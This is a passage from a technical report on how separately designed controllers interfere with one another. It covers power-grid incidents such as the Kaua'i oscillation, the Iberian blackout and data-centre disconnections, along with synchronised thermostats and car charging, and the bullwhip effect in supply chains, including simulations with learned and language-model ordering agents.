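All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a plant that fails them may still be stable. The shower with its valves swapped has a relative gain of 0.4 and µ = 1.22, so no controller with integral action meets the 1986 bound, although gentle ones work. The step limit of Yuan and colleagues can also be much too strict. For two inverters with a slope of 10 and a network gain of 0.9, it allows ε up to 0.024, but the errors die out for ε up to 0.2. The book has a companion to the 1986 bound that is easier to meet at low frequencies and harder at high ones. Engineers can't use one bound at low frequencies and the other at high ones, because the same bound has to hold at every frequency.

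This kind of caution can reduce performance, by an amount that depends on the case. For the identical inverters, the limit is exact and doesn't reduce performance. In the San Diego test, the local policies with the constraint still cut the cost by two-thirds.

A more serious objection is that somebody needs a model of the network to calculate the limits. Yuan and colleagues note that operators frequently reconfigure distribution grids, which changes X. One answer is to calculate the limit for the worst arrangement expected. If ten inverters may eventually share the single point, each gets a slope below 0.2 from the start. The first inverter on its own then removes only 9% of a voltage error, compared with 33% at a slope of 1. Saccani and colleagues offer a choice between one stricter limit for all planned arrangements and a limit that the neighbours recalculate at each change. The number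 of arrangements grows quickly when independent loops can switch on and off freely. Casasanta and Simpson-Porco's speed limit for integral controllers is the smallest over every combination of active loops, and 20 loops have more than a million combinations.

The limits also hold only for the dynamics included in the model. If the gradual inverters, with ε = 0.1 and a slope of 3, receive their readings one step late, the condition becomes ε·0.5·N·k < 1. The largest stable group then shrinks from twelve to six, so an inspector who left the delay out of the model would approve twice as many inverters as the line can take.

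Researchers can include a known delay in the model, and the small-gain condition can cover an unknown one if its effect on the signals is bounded. Yuan and colleagues also prove that moderate errors in measurement or communication cause only moderate deviations in voltage. But they leave the inverters' internal dynamics to future work, and their proof for the real, nonlinear grid holds only near the resting point; they don't say how near. Saccani and colleagues calculated their gains for voltages within 10 volts of the target and checked that every simulated run stayed in that range. An event they didn't simulate could push the voltage outside it, and the small-gain check would then no longer apply.

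## What interference has been seen in power grids and buildings?

Controllers in real power grids and buildings have interfered with one another in two main ways. Some undo part of each other's actions. Others act alike at the same moment because they share a design, a price or a clock, and their combined actions do damage that no single controller could. Preventing the first problem requires different controller speeds or a gap between the controllers' targets, while preventing the second requires some variety among the controllers or a limit on their combined action.

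Nearly all the recorded cases involve conventional automation, whose rules engineers wrote by hand. They show that the interference mechanisms are real, but not how often trained agents would trigger them. In the cases below, learned controllers appear only in simulations.

| Case | What happened | Controllers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaua'i, 2021 | Inverters drove a fast oscillation across an island grid | conventional | field |
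| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Actions against oscillations raised the voltage, and later power plants disconnected in a cascade | conventional, and human operators | field |
| Virginia, 2024 to 2026 | Data centres left the grid together | conventional | field |
| Alberta, 2023 | Electric cars charged together when power was cheap | schedules and apps | field experiment |
| Smart thermostats | Homes reheated at the same hour | schedules | records from homes |
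| Simulated districts and energy markets | Independent agents shifted peaks or failed to learn | learned | simulation |

### A heater against a cooler

Controllers can work against each other without any visible sign. Suppose two adjoining offices each have a unit that can heat and cool. The target is 22 °C in office 1 and 20 °C in office 2, it is 21 °C outside, and nothing else warms the rooms. For each degree of temperature difference, 100 watts flow between each office and the outside, and 200 watts flow between the two offices. To stay on target, office 1 needs 500 watts of heating and office 2 needs 500 watts of cooling. If no heat flowed between the offices, each would need only 100 watts.

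When someone opens the door between the offices, the heat flow rises to 1,000 watts per degree, and each unit has to run at 2,100 watts. Both rooms stay exactly on target, so the problem shows up only in the electricity bill. The relative gain of each thermostat with its own unit rises from 1.8 to about 5.8, well into the range that engineers associate with fighting loops.

A common remedy is to leave a gap between the temperatures at which heating and cooling start. If both units heat only below 20 °C and cool only above 23 °C, both rooms drift to 21 °C and neither unit runs. An agent rewarded for comfort and low energy use in its own room might let the temperature drift part of the way, but its reward would not include the energy this saves next door, so a shared objective would do better.

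Power companies have a similar problem with voltage regulators. Many transformers have a tap changer, a switch that adjusts the outgoing voltage in small steps. When two such transformers are connected in series, a step by the upstream one also changes the voltage at the downstream one. Suppose the voltage at both falls by 4%, each step corrects 2%, and each tap changer acts when its error exceeds 1.5%. If they act at the same time, the upstream one steps up twice. The downstream one steps up once, is 2% too high after the second upstream step, and has to step back down. If it had waited for the upstream one to finish, it would not have moved.

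However, waiting can also slow a needed response. Tap changers have delays and dead zones to avoid unnecessary operation, and *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) lists both among the reasons why Spain's grid responded slowly to the rising voltage on 28 April 2025.

### Inverters that oscillate

Inverters measure the voltage many times a second and adjust their current in response, which also changes the voltage at nearby inverters. In what engineers call a weak grid, a small change in current moves the voltage a lot. This raises the gain of each inverter's control loop, so software that works well elsewhere can overcorrect.

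At 5:30 a.m. on 21 November 2021, an oil-fired power plant on the Hawaiian island of Kaua'i suddenly disconnected, and the island's power system then oscillated at 18 to 20 cycles a second. Dong, Wang and colleagues believe this was the first report of inverters driving such an oscillation across a whole transmission system, though a small one (*Analysis of November 21, 2021, Kaua'i Island Power System 18–20 Hz Oscillations*, 2023).

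The whole system oscillates in such an event, so a recording from one plant isn't enough to tell whether that plant is driving the oscillation or following it. Dong and colleagues located the sources with two methods that trace the flow of power at the oscillation's frequency. They then reproduced the event in a detailed simulation, where they tested two remedies. Losing a conventional plant usually weakens a grid, which would fit the timing of the event.

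Bialek reports many spontaneous oscillations in power grids around the world since inverters began to replace conventional generators. He suspects that the inverters' many additional control loops interact harmfully, but says the subject is not well understood.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, affecting more than 50 million people. A panel of 49 experts, mostly from grid operators and regulators, investigated the blackout. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a summary published by the association of European grid operators, calls it the first blackout of its kind because excessive voltage caused it. The panel found no single root cause, and the factors it lists involve conventional controls, protection settings and manual switching.

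Reactive power explains most of the sequence. Devices that absorb it lower the voltage where they are connected. A heavily loaded power line absorbs it, while a lightly loaded one supplies it.

Two oscillations preceded the collapse. From 12:03 to about 12:08, the Iberian grid oscillated at 0.63 Hz, or once every 1.6 seconds. Bialek attributes this to a malfunction in the controls of one solar plant. From 12:19 to about 12:22, the Iberian grid oscillated against eastern Europe's at about 0.2 Hz, a known pattern. The Spanish and French operators responded with an agreed set of measures, which had a side effect.

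| Measure | Why it calms the oscillation | Why it raises the voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect power lines | strengthens the network | each line carries less, so it absorbs less reactive power |
| Cut exports to France | less power flows between the regions | the lines carry less |
| Switch off reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) | higher voltage improves damping | less reactive power is absorbed |

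Bialek counts ten reconnected lines and *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) counts eleven, but both say that reconnecting them improved the damping and worsened the overvoltage. This is interaction in the sense of the earlier sections, because the same actuators affect both damping and voltage. Lowering the voltage, in turn, makes oscillations harder to damp. But the measures did not push the grid over its limits. ENTSO-E describes the voltage afterwards as still within the operating range, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the final report, says the oscillations created the preconditions for the blackout but did not directly cause it.

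The cascade began at 12:32.

| Time | Event | Generation lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | about 500 |
| Same period | Small wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | 208 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip | 727 |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions trip | 928 |
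| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |

Most Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that at a typical power factor of 0.98, the initial drop of 500 MW removed about 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption. The generators behind the Granada transformer were absorbing another 165 MVAr when it tripped.

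Every plant has a relay that protects it by disconnecting it when the voltage is too high. These plants were also holding the voltage down, so each disconnection raised it for the others. The relays were not connected to one another, but they acted alike because they followed the same kind of rule on the same network. Some were stricter than the regulations allowed, and some tripped immediately instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass.

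Operators got little warning from the voltage they were watching. When the Granada transformer tripped, the 400 kV grid beside it was at 417.9 kV, below Spain's limit of 435 kV and Portugal's limit of 420 kV. Albustami and Taha point out that the relays measure the voltage inside the plant or in the local network behind it, where it can be higher.

The controls that should have stopped the voltage rise were too slow or too weak. Spanish operators switch reactors by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, partly because operators had switched some reactors off during the oscillations. Several conventional power stations delivered the required reactive power less than 75% of the time.

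Other automatic systems then made things worse, even though they worked as designed. When the frequency fell, the grid's defence plan disconnected customers to restore the balance. According to Bialek, this also removed equipment that absorbed reactive power and reduced the load on the lines, so the voltage rose again. A direct-current link to France kept transferring a constant amount of power until 12:33:24, after every other connection had failed.

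The panel's simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Iberia in step with Europe, according to a passage of the report quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*.

The panel wants generators to respond to voltage wherever possible and reactors to switch automatically. Portugal already required its renewable plants to help control voltage, and no generator there disconnected until 12:33:18. This supports the recommendation, though Portugal also had a lower voltage limit. The change would add many feedback loops to one network, so the slope limits from the previous section would matter more. Spain's system operator has begun authorising renewable plants to control voltage.

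### Data centres that leave together

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data centre load dropped off the grid in the eastern United States. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, attributes most of this loss to two automatic systems that each worked as intended.

A lightning arrestor had failed on a 230 kV line. The protection system disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, in case the fault had cleared. The fault was still there, so each attempt caused another dip in the voltage. There were six dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

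Data centres switch to batteries during a dip, and many return to the grid within moments. But some also count the dips, and a typical rule moves the whole site to backup power after three dips in one minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. The last column below applies that rule to NERC's times.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration (ms) | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|---|
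| 1 | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | 2 |

About 1,260 MW of data-centre load disconnected from the grid at the third voltage dip and stayed off for hours. (NERC's text places this at the third attempt to reconnect the line, but its table shows the second.) The sites disconnected at the same moment because they had similar rules and were exposed to the same dips. Without the reconnection attempts at 16 and 21 seconds, no minute would have contained more than two dips, and the typical rule, which disconnects a site after three dips in a minute, would not have triggered. Neither the line's owner nor a data centre could have found this conflict by testing its own equipment.

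The grid's frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Its voltage reached 7% above nominal before operators brought it down.

PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and several other states, reports another loss of about 1,500 MW on 17 February 2025 and one of about 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026. In the 2026 event, a fault on a single line caused 2,970 MW of data centres to disconnect. Losing that load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. (The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM's total load fell by only 3,779 MW.) The second wave followed the same pattern as the Iberian cascade, with loads disconnecting instead of generators. A rule that counts three voltage dips would not explain the first wave if there was only one dip. PJM's staff instead blame settings that are too sensitive to voltage.

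Earlier, wind and solar inverters had similarly sensitive settings, and PJM and its members adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. NERC (2026) has since reviewed crypto-mining sites that also drop off the grid during voltage dips. The US energy regulator has ordered binding standards for computing loads, and PJM expects the rules on staying connected through a dip to arrive in 2027.

### When everyone responds to one price

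Prices can link controllers that have no other connection. In *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011) study households that pay the wholesale price of electricity as it changes. The grid operator sets a price, consumers use more or less electricity in response, and the change in demand affects the next price. This feedback loop can be unstable.

A simplified example shows the condition. Suppose generators supply 100 MW more for every €1 rise in the price. Each of N homes has a controller that uses 0.1 kW less for every €1. In each interval, the operator sets the price that would bring out enough generation to meet the demand it has just seen. If the price is x euros above the level at which supply and demand balance, the homes use 0.0001·N·x MW less, and the next price is off by

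x(next) = −(N / 1,000,000) · x.

| Interval | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price error with 600,000 homes (€) | 10 | −6 | 3.6 | −2.2 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| Price error with 1,200,000 homes (€) | 10 | −12 | 14.4 | −17.3 | 20.7 | −24.9 |

The swings die out with fewer than a million homes and grow with more, although each home behaves the same way in both cases. Whether they grow depends on the consumers' response to the price divided by the producers' response. Roozbehani and colleagues treat much more general supply and demand curves and call the largest such ratio the maximal relative price elasticity. As this ratio rises, prices become more volatile, and the system may become unstable once it exceeds 1. Home batteries and automatic demand response both raise the ratio.

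Their model leaves out congested lines and limits on generators, which in a real market would eventually stop the swings from growing. The instability also depends on the operator not knowing how consumers will respond, because consumers do not bid in the market. If they submitted their demand at each price, as generators submit their supply, the operator could calculate the balancing price directly.

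Even a fixed price schedule can synchronise people's equipment. *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a field experiment with 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada. From July 2023, one group earned 3.5 cents per kWh for charging at home between 10 pm and 6 am or between 10 am and 2 pm. A second group earned the same rate at any hour but let an app schedule the charging. A control group had neither the payment nor the app scheduling.

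Bailey and colleagues put electric cars into groups of ten and treated each group as if it shared a transformer, because too few neighbours own them to strain a real one. They gave each group a capacity between 12 and 24 kW, which let one to three cars charge at once alongside the households' other demand. Ten cars charging together at a typical power of just under 7 kW each would need nearly 70 kW.

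The cheap hours moved charging away from the evening peak, as intended. But so many cars then charged at once that the groups exceeded their capacity more than twice as often as at peak times before the experiment. The app avoided this by having the cars in a group take turns. Active users opted out of less than 1% of its scheduling events, but 20 of the 70 cars assigned to the app left the experiment, compared with 9 of the 70 assigned to cheap hours. Software problems, mainly with Teslas, probably account for part of the difference.

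In a simulation in *Values of Coordinated Residential Space Heating in Demand Response Provision* (2022), households that each optimised their heating against the same price chose similar schedules, and their total demand oscillated strongly.

### Thermostats that share a clock

Many smart thermostats lower the temperature at night and reheat the home in the morning. In *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (2022), Lee and Zhang of Cornell University used data that Ecobee thermostat owners had agreed to share. They found that the morning peak in heating demand was on average 40% higher than earlier estimates, which had not accounted for this reheating. The thermostats do not communicate, but their schedules coincide because people get up at similar times.

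Zhang told Utility Dive that this was not yet a problem, since few homes had heat pumps, but would become one as more homes switched to electric heating. Exact synchronisation is easy to fix with random start delays, which Cornell's graduate housing uses to protect the local network. But delays of a few minutes do little about a peak that lasts for hours, for which Zhang suggests better insulation.

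A central command can synchronise thermostats even more tightly. Suppose 1,000 homes each have a 3 kW heater that runs for 20 minutes in every hour, at random times, so together they draw a steady 1 MW. Each thermostat switches its heater on at the bottom of a narrow temperature band and off at the top. If a grid operator raises every band by its full width, all the heaters switch on together and draw 3 MW. Later they are all off at once, and if the homes are identical, the total keeps swinging between 3 MW and zero.

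Bendtsen and Sridharan (2013), in *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, propose a rule that lets thermostats get out of step with each other without messages or a central manager. They prove that it works when all the units are identical, and in simulations it also damps the swings of a mixed population.

### Learned agents in simulated districts

Most tests of learned controllers in groups of buildings run in simulators. CityLearn, one of the best known, models a district of buildings with batteries, solar panels and other equipment, and researchers use it to compare learned controllers with conventional ones.

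In *MERLIN* (2023), a separate learned policy controls each building's battery and ignores what the other buildings do. This protects residents' privacy, but the paper warns that independent agents may shift the district's peak to another hour instead of reducing it, as the cheap hours in Alberta did. It cites MARLISA, an earlier CityLearn agent that uses its prediction of the whole district's consumption as an input. Agents that accounted for one another's effects in this way provided more flexibility than independent ones. Another group got better results by sharing district-level data and rewarding cooperation.

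Later work adds the power network to the simulation. *GridLearn* (2021) trains agents to regulate voltage on a standard network with 33 connection points, and has them all act at the same moment because this is most likely to cause oscillations. *AutoB2G* (2026) puts eight buildings on a model of a low-voltage network and trains controllers either on the buildings' objectives alone or on joint objectives that include the grid. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) studies how agents should divide responsibility for a shared limit, and uses three CityLearn buildings as one of its tests. Both 2026 papers train each method only three times in their building tests, so small differences between methods may be chance.

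The newest version of the simulator, *CityLearn v3* (2026), adds failures that occur in real buildings, such as a meter that stops reporting or a battery command that is never carried out. It also records both what an agent requested and what the equipment did, so researchers can see when a command had no effect. For example, a request to charge a car that has already left is recorded with a charging power of zero.

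*Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026) compares standard learning methods, with and without central training, for agents that trade electricity in a simulated local market. With PPO, a method that keeps each update to a policy small, agents that trained independently reached 94.4% of the result of central training. With SAC, which encourages random exploration and reuses stored trials, they fell 73.7% short of that result. SAC did well when the agents trained with a shared critic, a network that estimates how good their actions are, and then acted separately.

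According to the paper, SAC collapsed because its random exploration compounded without a shared critic. Outdated stored trials may also have contributed. APPO, which did best without central training, corrects for the difference between an agent's old policy and its current one. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered more here than independence. But every agent in each comparison used the same algorithm, so the results do not cover a market in which one owner's agents run PPO and another's run SAC.

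## How do separate ordering agents disturb a supply chain?

A warehouse that reorders goods is a control loop. The stock is the controlled variable, the order quantity is the actuator, sales are the disturbance, and the delay is the time between placing an order and receiving the goods. In a supply chain, each firm's orders are its supplier's sales, so a firm that changes its orders to correct its own stock disturbs its supplier's stock.

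The delay can cause swings even in a single firm. Suppose a shop sells 4 cases a week, wants 12 in stock, and receives each order three weeks after placing it. Every week it orders 4 cases plus the gap between 12 and its current stock. One week, customers take 2 extra cases. The shop orders 2 extra that week and 2 extra in each of the next two weeks, because the first 2 have not yet arrived. When all 6 extra cases have come in, the stock is 4 above the target, and as the shop keeps following the same rule, the stock later falls to 8 below.

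A shop that counted the goods on order as part of its stock would order the 2 extra cases once and stop. Under this order-up-to rule, a firm orders enough each week to bring its stock, plus the goods on order, minus what it still owes customers, up to a target level.

### Why orders vary more than sales

Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that shops sold nappies at a steady rate, but retailers' orders fluctuated and wholesalers' orders fluctuated even more. They called this the bullwhip effect. Its usual measure is the bullwhip ratio, the variance of a firm's orders divided by the variance of customer demand.

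Business schools demonstrate the effect with the beer game, which originated at MIT around 1960. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next firm up, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Sterman (1989) studied the results and blamed the players' reasoning because, like the shop above, they ignored much of what they had already ordered.

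Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, showed that rational firms cause the effect too. They began with four conditions under which it disappears:

- The firm does not use past sales to forecast.
- The supplier never runs out, and the delay is fixed.
- Placing an order has no fixed cost.
- The price stays the same.

Under these conditions, the best rule is to order up to a constant target, so each order equals the previous period's sales. The bullwhip effect returns if any one condition fails. A firm that forecasts demand raises its target after a busy week because it expects more sales to follow. If goods are scarce, buyers inflate their orders to get a larger share. If each order has a fixed cost, buyers order rarely and in bulk, and if the price varies, they stock up when it is low.

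Their formulas for bulk ordering also show that the supplier's orders vary more when shops order on the same days. Suppose 20 shops each sell about 10 cases a day, with a standard deviation of 3, and each orders every fifth day. If the shops spread their orders evenly over the days, the supplier's daily orders have a standard deviation of 13 cases, the same as total daily sales. If the shops choose their days at random, the standard deviation is 90. If they all order on the same day, it is 400, because the supplier receives orders for about 1,000 cases one day and none for the next four. Thermostats that share a clock cause the same kind of peak.

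Croson and Donohue later removed all these causes from the beer game, and the bullwhip effect persisted, partly because players still did not fully count goods on order. Both explanations therefore hold. An ordering agent that reasoned perfectly would avoid the mistake Sterman identified but could still amplify swings in demand for the reasons Lee and colleagues give.

### How much a forecast amplifies

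Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated the effect of forecasting alone. A firm sets its target to L weeks of expected sales, where L is the delay, and estimates weekly sales by averaging the last p weeks. When a new week enters the average and an old one drops out, the target moves by L/p times the difference between them. The firm orders this change on top of replacing what it sold:

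order = (1 + L/p) · (last week's sales) − (L/p) · (sales p weeks before that).

If sales in different weeks are independent, the variance of the orders is the sum of the squared weights times the variance of sales. The bullwhip ratio is therefore

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

If the firm also adjusts a safety stock, the ratio can be higher, so the formula is a lower bound. With a 2-week delay and a 5-week average, the bound is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12.

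When a wholesaler applies the same rule to the retailer's orders, the bounds multiply, giving 2.12 × 2.12 = 4.49. The exact ratio is higher, at 5.12, because the retailer's orders are no longer independent from week to week. The table shows what happens when customers buy 10 extra cases in one week.

| | Next order | Five weeks later | Ten weeks later | Bullwhip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | +14 | −4 | 0 | 2.12 |
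| Wholesaler that sees only the retailer's orders | +19.6 | −11.2 | +1.6 | 5.12 |
| Wholesaler that sees customer sales | +18 | −8 | 0 | 3.88 |

Sharing the sales data helps because the wholesaler no longer forecasts from an already distorted signal. The effect remains, though, because the wholesaler still has to replace what the retailer took, including the 4 extra cases, and also raises its own target to cover its own delay. *The Bullwhip Effect*, a chapter by Chen and colleagues on the same work, shows that when firms share sales data, L in the formula for each firm becomes the total delay up to that firm. For four firms with these settings, the ratio is 9.3 with sharing and at least 20.2 without it.

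Averaging over 20 weeks instead of 5 also helps. It reduces one firm's ratio from 2.12 to 1.22, but the firm then needs 20 weeks to fully recognise a real change in demand.

### Damped ordering rules

Dejonckheere, Disney and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring and avoiding the bullwhip effect*, treated the ordering rule as a controller and tested it with steady waves of demand at different frequencies. They proved that an order-up-to rule that forecasts demand always amplifies variation in demand, whatever the forecasting method. Their remedy is to correct only a fraction of the gap between target and actual stock with each order. Disney, Farasyn and colleagues (2006), in *Taming the bullwhip effect whilst watching customer service*, note that such partial corrections are "second nature to control engineers", especially in process plants.

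The next table applies the idea to the firm with a two-week delay, with the forecast held fixed to isolate the effect of damping. Both variances are relative to the variance of sales.

| Share of the gap corrected each week | Variance of orders | Variance of stock |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Half | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| A quarter | 0.14 | 3.29 |

Smoother orders make the firm's stock less predictable, so it needs a larger safety margin. *Variance amplification and the golden ratio in production and inventory control* (Disney, Towill and Van de Velde, 2004) shows that if the variances of orders and stock matter equally, the best share of the gap to correct is 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. Like any proportional controller, the damped rule with a fixed forecast also leaves a lasting error after a permanent change in demand. If sales rise permanently by 10 cases a week, a firm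 that corrects half the gap settles with its stock and goods on order together 20 cases below target.

Firms whose current rule is poor may not face this trade-off. Polley and Weigel, of the printer company Lexmark, report that a new planning system for toner cut the bullwhip ratio from 5.4 to 0.94 and also made the stock less variable.

### Agents in the beer game

Researchers have trained agents for this game for about a decade. In *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, Oroojlooyjadid and Nazari (2017) trained an agent that uses a neural network to estimate the long-run cost of each possible order. The agent had only its own firm's data but aimed to minimise the whole chain's cost. They recommended the method especially for chains in which other firms behave irrationally or unpredictably.

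In *Collaborating in a competitive world* (2025), a mix of different reinforcement learning agents reduced the bullwhip effect, but identical agents did not because they bought too much. The supply chain was short, and the expectation that mixed agents would also do well in a longer one is untested.

Most experiments from 2026 use language models, which read a text description of the firm's situation and reply with an order. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put one model in charge of each of the four firms and ran the 25-week game 30 times with the same customer demand. With the best untrained model, Qwen-3 4B, total cost was 77% lower than for teams of students who had played under the same conditions. But the standard deviation of total cost across runs was 26% of the mean, and the variation in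 orders grew from the retailer to the factory.

The variation arose even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so the agents caused it. Taking the majority vote of 10 or even 100 answers for each order did not help. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy, and that combining their answers only reproduces the same faulty policy.

Telling every agent the current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. A five-week demand history with an analysis of its volatility helped the weakest model a great deal, but the stronger models did worse with it than with the current figure alone.

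### Trained together or apart

Long and colleagues then trained Qwen-3 4B in two ways. In the first, one shared model learned from the experience of all four firms, and a copy then ran each firm using only local data. The average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the cost of the worst run fell from 2,847 to 1,353. In the second, each firm trained its own model on its own costs, and the result was worse than with no training.

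This is the closest test so far of separately built ordering agents, and its results are discouraging. Long and colleagues attribute the separate agents' failure to the lack of a signal about the whole chain's cost. That explanation is doubtful because the best version of their shared model, like the separate models, scored each order by the later costs of the firm that placed it. The main remaining difference is that the shared model learned from four firms' experience, while each separate model learned from only one firm's. The separate agents might therefore have failed partly because their data wasn't varied enough, which more training could fix.

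Capping each firm's spending at twice the total customer demand cut the untrained model's average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%. An earlier passage of the paper gives only 3% for a budget limit on the same model. A firm can impose such a cap on its own agent without consulting anyone. But if it bases the cap on past demand and demand then grows several times over, it will run out of stock.

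### Calm chains and wild ones

Two studies from November 2026 reached opposite results on the bullwhip effect. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), four agents each ran one company for 12 periods, with demand of about 12 units a period and a public message board. The table shows the average bullwhip ratios over three games without disruption. The order-up-to rule bases orders on a demand forecast, and the pass-through rule orders what the customer ordered.

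| Who places the orders | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through rule | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Order-up-to rule | 5.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 130.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 52.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 13.1 |

The agents amplified swings in demand mainly by ordering in bulk, although orders had no fixed cost. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in roughly half of their decisions. The agents used most of their messages on the board to share orders, stock levels or forecasts, which evidently did not prevent the swings. Amar did not run the game without the board, so its effect is unknown.

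The differences between models are unreliable. When Amar replayed the games with a fire at the supplier, using the same demand and the same model, the supplier's ratio in one game went from 8.0 to 134.2. The chain amplifies small differences, including random variation in a model's early answers.

Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested four stronger models in a chain of retailer, wholesaler, importer and factory. In normal weather, the average bullwhip ratio was below 1 at every firm, but some of the models held far more stock than necessary. The researchers also told the agents the exact distribution of customer demand, so there was no need to forecast, and asked them to minimise the whole chain's cost, whereas Amar's agents were each scored on their own company.

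Joo and colleagues then sent all four firms the same warning that a typhoon might close the importer's port. The chance was 50% at first, and four days later an update changed it to 70% or 30%.

| Model at every firm | Cost in normal weather, compared with an order-up-to rule | Extra cost per run caused by the warning | Share of goods on order that the agents counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4% | 17 | 69–90% |
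| GPT-6.2 Sol | +16% | 26 | 47–80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +44% | 62 | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +77% | 169 | 27% or less |

The order-up-to rule cost about 593 per run in normal weather. With ten demand patterns per model, the extra cost is statistically clear only for the two Claude models. Sonnet was worse at counting goods on order than Sterman's human players, who counted about 34% of them.

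Like the cheap charging hours in Alberta, the warning prompted many agents to act at once, which caused much of the harm. Only the importer receives goods through the port, but most of the retailers and wholesalers stocked up too. Simple formulas fail in the same way. When the importer alone added a buffer equal to the expected shortage, the order-up-to chain's cost hardly changed, but when every firm added the same buffer, the cost rose by 63.

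In all three language-model studies, the same underlying model ran every firm in a given game. None tested a retailer's agent from one developer against a wholesaler's agent from another.

### Where the comparison with a chemical plant ends

In most of the plants described so far, the controllers affect one another. In a supply chain with enough stock, the influence runs one way. The retailer's order lowers the wholesaler's stock, but the wholesaler's own order does not change the retailer's stock as long as the wholesaler can deliver. The relative gain does not measure one-way effects, so it is exactly 1 for every firm, even in the chain of four whose last firm has a bullwhip ratio above 20. The chain also has no hidden loop, so it is stable if each firm's ordering is stable alone, however much it amplifies swings in orders.

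Dejonckheere and colleagues took a useful measure from control theory. When demand rises and falls in a steady wave, the measure is the height of the wave in a firm's orders divided by the height of the wave in the orders it receives. If this ratio does not exceed 1 at any frequency, the firm passes on no wave larger than it received, and any number of such firms can form a chain without amplifying the wave. A firm can check its own ratio without knowing anything about the others, whereas an inverter's limit depends on its neighbours.

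The damped rule with a fixed forecast passes this test, but no firm that fully restores its stock after a lasting rise in sales can pass it. Higher sales mean more goods in transit, so over the whole adjustment the firm has to order more than it sells, which makes the ratio exceed 1 at some frequencies. A chain of such firms can limit amplification but not avoid it altogether.

Shortages make the influence run both ways again. Suppose two retailers each need 60 cases, and the supplier has only 100 to divide in proportion to their orders. If both order 60, each gets 50. If one orders 120, it gets 67 and the other gets 33. If both order 120, each gets 50 again, but the supplier receives orders for 240 cases, twice the real need. Joo and colleagues cite an experiment by Cui and colleagues in which early shortage alerts more than doubled stockpiling by language-model buyers in a simulated drug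 market, while total supply hardly changed.

Firms can also compete for stock along the chain. In the typhoon runs where the port closed after the 70% update, Sonnet's wholesaler drew down the importer's stock, and the importer's backlog tripled. Testing the agents only while goods are plentiful would miss this loop, much as testing with both controllers running misses what happens when one valve saturates. When cars are scarce, General Motors divides them among dealers according to past sales, which removes the incentive to inflate orders.

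The firms in a chain also have separate owners with different aims. Disney and colleagues ask why a retailer should smooth its orders when its supplier gets the savings and the retailer pays for the extra stock. They mention two possible reasons: the supplier may be able to deliver faster, or may pay the retailer for the smoother orders.

Lee and colleagues prefer to have one firm forecast and order for the others, as Procter & Gamble does for the nappies that Wal-Mart sells. This corresponds to giving coupled variables to one controller. The retailer must give the supplier its sales figures and control of its orders, which is harder to accept when the supplier also serves the retailer's competitors.

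## What should be tested, and by whom, before another controller is connected?

Each owner can test its own controller, but only someone who can switch all the controllers on and off can test them together. That is usually the company that runs the gas plant or mobile network. Mobile networks have unusually detailed written rules for the problem because their newer standards let operators install control programs from several vendors on the same equipment.

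### Control programs in a mobile network

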